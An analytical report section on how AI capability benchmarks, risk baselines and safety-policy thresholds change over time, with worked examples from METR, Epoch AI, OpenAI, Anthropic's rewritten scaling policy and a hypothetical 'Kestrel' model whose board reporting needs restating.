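To measure a model's ability, METR has to give it some tasks it can solve and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR struggled to set an upper limit on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

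Saturation matters most when a developer wants to show that a model is below a threshold. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes. If the threshold is 40 hours, the model is clearly below it even at the top of that range. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a best estimate of 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the interval includes the threshold, the test can no longer rule out that the model has reached it.

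The same suite can still show that a model has passed a lower threshold, such as 2 hours. It can also give the false impression that progress has stopped, because if a model scores 96%, its successors can gain at most 4 points, however much they improve. A developer should therefore stop using a test as evidence of safety well before models reach the maximum score, and treat the threshold as crossed until it has a harder test.

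METR added harder tasks in November 2026. In the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the additions include tasks far longer than the old ones and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

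The longer tasks can measure longer horizons, but their results start a new data series. If a company reports a horizon from the November tasks next to last spring's, directors can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the change in tasks.

### Errors in the test, and changes in the work

Test makers also correct mistakes in their tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems at its launch in July 2025 and now has 43. The best score at launch was about 5%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

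Errors can't explain most of that rise. Suppose correct answers to 42% of the problems in the hardest tier had been marked wrong. A model that scored 5% would have solved about 9%. But a perfect model would have scored only 58%, so if a developer's cut-off for a dangerous capability were 60%, no model could have reached it.

When a company measures AI on its own work, the work changes between reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI also warned that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

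A change in the mix of tasks could shift the overall success rate a lot, because agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time and at writing code for running models only 25% of the time. If staff split their requests equally between the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If they then made 70% of their requests about monitoring, the rate would rise to 63%, even though the agents had not improved at either task. OpenAI could separate changes in the mix from changes in the agents' performance by also calculating each month's rate with March's mix of tasks.

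OpenAI's figures also conflict with METR's. METR's lowest estimate for Sol is 11.3 hours, yet months later OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's benchmark greatly overstates how long a research task AI can complete in practice. He is probably right that messy work is harder than a self-contained test, but part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an OpenAI researcher who knows the code could finish the same task much faster. Reports to a board should show the two measures as separate series, because an "hour" means something different in each.

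### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A company can change a threshold without changing the test. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

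Anthropic had doubts about specifying tests and protections in advance. It also argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development.

Critics saw this as the loss of a firm commitment. The AI policy publication Transformer headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm. Anthropic has a point that a promise it wouldn't keep protects nobody. But it gave up the promise just as its models were approaching the levels at which it might have had to act, which is when such a commitment is most useful.

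Reports from before and after the policy rewrite are not directly comparable. A model that needed the ASL-3 safeguards under the 2025 policy might have no equivalent label in 2026, even though its risk could be the same. For at least a year after such a change, a developer can report what both the old and the new policy would require for each model. Directors would then see whether a lighter requirement came from a safer model or from a new rule.

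Even when a threshold stays the same, it can be unclear what counts toward it. In August Anthropic reported that it had not reached the doubled pace of AI progress specified in its threshold for automated research, and invited METR to check. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the question and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

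METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic would then be past a threshold that requires the pace to double with AI as the main cause, but just short of one that requires AI alone to double it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic removed much of METR's reasoning about causes from the public version, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

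The estimate also depends on which models an analyst includes. thezvi explains that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who plotted only public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. A report on the pace of progress therefore needs to list the models it includes and say whether any are unreleased.

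### Fixed and moving baselines

The result of METR's comparison with an earlier period also depends on which period is used. If Anthropic keeps up its doubled pace for another year, an October 2027 report that compares each year with the last will show no speed-up, while one that always compares with 2025 will still show a doubling.

Risk estimates require the same choice of baseline. In the earlier example, attacks on large companies would cost $100 million a year without AI and $195 million with an unsafeguarded Kestrel. Suppose rivals then release models that raise the cost to $160 million even if Kestrel is not released, while the total with Kestrel remains $195 million.

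| Baseline | Harm without Kestrel | Added by Kestrel | Share that safeguards must remove to stay within $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: no AI | $100 million | $95 million | 79% |
| Marginal: other models available | $160 million | $35 million | 43% |

Kestrel appears to have become much safer under the marginal baseline because its competitors released more dangerous products. The developer could weaken Kestrel's safeguards and still meet its own limit.

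The argument for the marginal figure is that it measures what the decision can change. Withholding Kestrel would prevent $35 million in losses, because criminals would use the other models to cause the rest. But suppose two companies sell equally capable models with the same safeguards. Each can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost nothing, since criminals could switch to the other one, even though the two models together may have added $95 million in losses.

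The Frontier Model Forum warns about "risk creep", which is the gradual version of this. If five successive releases each add $20 million in harm, reports that compare each release with the previous one will show $20 million every time, while a report that compares the fifth release with a fixed baseline from before the first will show $100 million.

A fixed baseline gets harder to measure over time. OpenAI compares how much its models help with biological weapons to how much the tools of 2021 did, but a trial in 2026 would need participants who avoid AI entirely, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants who had learned their skills with AI would still benefit from that help during the trial.

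Directors need both figures. The fixed figure should be the main series because it shows how far total risk has risen, while the marginal figure helps them decide what to do about a particular model. Each should come with its date and a list of what was counted as already available.

### Four quarters of Kestrel

Suppose Kestrel's developer reports a break-in score every quarter. In the third quarter it replaces its 100 exercises with 200 harder ones, and in the fourth it lowers the cut-off for High from 60% to 50%. These are the figures as management first published them:

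| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Early Kestrel | Kestrel | Kestrel | Kestrel 2 |
| Score | 52% | 65% | 48% | 58% |
| Cut-off for High | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Tier | Below High | High | Below High | High |

Kestrel seems to leave the High tier in the third quarter, although nobody has changed the model. In the fourth quarter, management seems to have adopted a stricter rule.

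To repair the series, the developer gives each version of the test and the threshold a number and records the scoring rule with it. METR does much of this publicly. It dates its corrections, keeps the old horizons beside the new ones, and publishes its code and data so that outsiders can recalculate the horizons.

The developer then runs its older models on the new test, which it can do only if it has kept them in working order. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its old series, partly because some were no longer available. For models that it can't run again, a developer can keep the old score on the chart and mark it with a different symbol.

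Early Kestrel scores 35% on the new test. The restated table includes 95% intervals:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Early Kestrel | Kestrel | Kestrel | Kestrel 2 |
| Test 1, 100 exercises | 52% (42–62%) | 65% (55–74%) | Test retired | Test retired |
| Test 2, 200 exercises | 35% (29–42%), run in Q3 | 48% (41–55%), run in Q3 | 48% (41–55%) | 58% (51–65%) |
| Tier under threshold 1: 60% on test 1, about 43% on test 2 | Below High | High | High | High |
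| Tier under threshold 2: 50% on test 2 | Below High | Below High | Below High | High |

Both older models scored 17 points lower on test 2 than on test 1, so the old cut-off of 60% corresponds to about 43% on the new test. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two models, and running a few more old ones would improve it. It is still enough to show that Kestrel never left High under the original rule, and that the new cut-off of 50% is about 7 points looser than the old one, although it looks 10 points stricter.

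With the intervals, readers are less likely to make too much of small changes. The score rose by 10 points from Kestrel to Kestrel 2, but the 95% interval for that rise is roughly 0 to 20 points. A chart should have a vertical line at the third quarter for the new test and another at the fourth for the new threshold. It should not connect the scores from test 1 to those from test 2.

If management chose the new cut-off after seeing Kestrel 2's score, it could have picked 60% to keep the model below High. The internal team that checks the controls should therefore fix the cut-off before anyone tests the next model. It should also explain to the directors why Kestrel's level of skill required safeguards in the second quarter but no longer would. Management may have a good reason for the change, such as evidence that criminals gain less from Kestrel than the experts had expected, but the old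 threshold should stay in force until the directors accept that reason.
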